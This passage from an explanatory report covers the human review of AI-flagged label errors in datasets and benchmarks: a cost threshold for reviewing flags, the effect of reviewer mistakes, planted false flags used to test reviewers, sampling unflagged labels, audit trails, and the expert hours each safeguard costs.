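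Even a good procedure wastes time if the flags are poor. A flag is worth reviewing when the expected value of a fix exceeds the cost of the review:

pV > c,

where p is the chance that the flag is right, V is the value of correcting the label, and c is the cost of the review. Expert time is a convenient unit for both V and c. Suppose a review takes 10 minutes. At SAR-Agent's precision on BIRD, 83%, a review pays if a correct label is worth more than 12 minutes of an expert's time. In the invented dataset with 50 errors among 1,000 labels, where precision was only 19%, the label has to be worth more than 53 minutes.

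*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI reviewer that checks financial briefs. A full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error takes up 10 hours, so checking saves time on average when the chance of an error exceeds 4.5% (27 / 600 minutes). With the error rate available, the reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched near that threshold. An auditor who handled flags this way would stop learning about the weak ones, so it makes sense to also review a small sample of the flags below the threshold.

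The value of a fix varies. One wrong label in a 300-item test that many companies use matters more than one in a training set of half a million product titles. A fix is also worth more if it exposes a repeated mistake, such as the missing instruction in RuleArena Tax that affected 27 labels. The chance that a flag is right varies too, so an auditor with limited time should start with the flags that have the highest pV / c. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) instead sends experts the items on which a model is least certain. That suits a new dataset, where the model's answer becomes the label unless an expert reviews the item, but in an audit the old label stays until someone changes it.

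The simple rule assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they accept a share a of the true flags and a share m of the false ones, and a broken label does as much harm as a fixed one does good, the rule becomes

(pa − (1 − p)m)V > c.

With a = 90% and m = 10%, a label in the cleaner dataset has to be worth about 114 minutes to justify a 10-minute review, more than twice the earlier figure. If reviewers accepted 21% of the false flags, the reviews would do about as much harm as good, however much a label was worth. An auditor therefore needs to know a and m.

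### Testing reviewers with planted false flags

An auditor can estimate m by planting false flags. The auditor picks labels that experts have already confirmed, has the agent argue that they are wrong, and mixes these flags with the agent's ordinary flags. The share of planted flags that reviewers accept is the estimate of m. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar check for people who label data with an AI assistant. The assistant deliberately gives a wrong label on some tasks, called sentinel tasks, and people earn a bonus if they still answer correctly.

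Suppose a reviewer accepts 4 of 40 planted flags, or 10%. The cleaner dataset has 186 real false flags, so at that rate the reviewer would damage about 19 correct labels. This estimate is imprecise, because 4 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%, which would mean 5 to 44 damaged labels. The estimate is still far more useful than the number of flags the reviewer accepted, which doesn't show how many acceptances were mistakes.

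If the reviewer also accepts 90% of the 43 true flags, the review fixes 39 labels and makes 19 correct ones wrong, reducing the number of wrong labels from 50 to 30. A third of the 58 changes would be wrong. The audit's apparent precision would be 25% (58 confirmed flags out of 229), although the real figure is 19%.

Having a second, equally accurate reviewer check those 58 labels would change the result considerably if the two made their mistakes independently. Both would accept about 35 of the true flags and only 2 of the false ones, leaving 17 wrong labels even before a senior expert looks at the 21 flags on which they disagree. But the second reviewer adds little if both read the same persuasive reason for a flag and believe it. Planting the same false flags with both reviewers would show how often this happens.

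False flags planted to test reviewers have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. A flag claiming that K-12 stops at grade 8 is so easy to reject that it would make reviewers look better than they are. The best source is false flags from an earlier audit, such as the 46 that experts rejected on BIRD, provided the reviewers haven't seen them. The auditor should also plant some flags on known errors, since a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on the false ones. Including confirmed errors without flags would test whether reviewers still look for problems when the agent has found none.

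The auditor should tell reviewers beforehand that some flags are tests. This is fairer to them, but it may make them more careful, in which case the test understates m. If they stay more careful for the whole audit, that is a benefit. Afterwards, the auditor must restore every label that a reviewer changed because of a planted flag.

### Looking where there is no flag

However carefully people review the flagged labels, they won't find the errors that the agent missed if they check only those labels. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a similar system for food benefits in the United States, in which AI flags discrepancies in applicants' files for staff to check. The AI could detect a wrongly copied wage, but not income that the applicant had never reported.

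In the simulation, checking a flag took 5 minutes, and an ordinary check of one part of a file took 10. Checking only the flags brought 19 of the study's 27 states and other jurisdictions, all of which started at or above the error limit, below it. When staff also checked unflagged files, starting with those that a statistical model rated most risky, 26 got below it. These numbers depend on assumed detection rates, so they are not evidence about language models. But an agent would also miss any error that leaves no trace in what it reads.

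Flagged files also received no further checks in the simulation, so any other errors in them remained. In a label audit, a reviewer who opens an item to check a flag should look at the rest of the item too.

Under the review-cost rule, reading unflagged labels to fix them is seldom worthwhile. Only 0.9% of them are wrong in the cleaner dataset. Reading a random sample is still useful for estimating recall. Land's *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, found that 3% of unflagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 81% of flagged ones. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) included such a sample in its review of 150 recorded attempts at computer tasks. Two groups of people judged all 74 attempts on which two language models disagreed, along with 30 drawn at random from those on which the models agreed.

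### A record of every decision

Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail." For label audits, the trail should have an entry for every flag, including rejected ones. An entry for the K-12 item might look like this (the reviewers' part is invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | School enrolment question, with the version of BIRD |
| Old label | Query that sorts by "Enrollment (K-12)" |
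| Flag | The column includes kindergarten, but the question asks for grades 1 to 12 |
| Reviewer's first answer | Query without kindergarten, fairly certain |
| Evidence | Definition of K-12, and the results of both queries |
| Decision | Label wrong; a second reviewer agreed |
| Change | New query; the note about K-12 deleted |
| Effect on scores | Saved answers no longer valid, so models must answer again |

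The record should include the reviewer's first answer, which is easy to leave out. It should also include rejected flags, because they save the next auditor from repeating the same investigation and provide material for planted flags. Keeping the old label makes it easy to reverse a decision that later turns out to be wrong.

The record should also include the rules for reaching a decision, preferably written before the first review. Before any reviewer began, Agarwaal and colleagues wrote down how they would turn answers into results and stored a digital fingerprint of their analysis code. OpenAI didn't publish such a rule, so readers don't know what happened to the 37 flagged tasks that the engineers didn't count as broken.

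Audits vary widely in how much of the review they publish. Ye and colleagues released both the agents' labels from before the physicians' review and the final labels, so anyone can see what the physicians changed. Zhai and colleagues record which part of each question changed and why. Epoch AI keeps the old version of FrontierMath available, but most of the problems are private, and it can't publish the answers without spoiling the test. It could still publish the number of flags that reviewers rejected and the types of error they found.

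### What the safeguards cost

The following estimate applies the whole procedure to the 229 flags in the cleaner dataset of 1,000 labels. It assumes that reviewing a flag takes 10 minutes when the agent's report is visible from the start and 18 minutes when the reviewer answers before seeing it, which matches the 77% increase in the advertising study. The other times are rough guesses.

| Safeguard | Work | Expert hours |
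|---|---|---|
| One review of each flag | 229 flags, 10 minutes each | 38 |
| Answering before seeing the agent's report | 8 extra minutes per flag | 31 |
| Separate second review of accepted flags | 58 flags, 18 minutes each | 17 |
| Senior expert for disagreements | 21 flags, 30 minutes each | 11 |
| Planted false flags | 40 flags, 18 minutes each | 12 |
| Sample of unflagged labels | 100 labels, 20 minutes each | 33 |
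| Written record | 229 flags, 2 minutes each | 8 |
| Total | | 150 |

The safeguards make the review take about four times as many hours, but still less than half of the 333 hours that one expert would need to read all 1,000 labels at 20 minutes each. The table leaves out the time needed to confirm the labels behind the planted flags and the time specialists later spend on undecidable items. If half of the labels in a dataset were wrong, most items would be flagged, and reading everything might be simpler.

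An auditor with only 65 hours could keep the single review, the separate second review of accepted flags and the written record, which together take 63 hours. The auditor would then have no estimate of how many errors the agent missed, and no measurement of how often the reviewers accept a false flag. The second review takes about an hour for each correct label it saves, if the reviewers' mistakes are independent.
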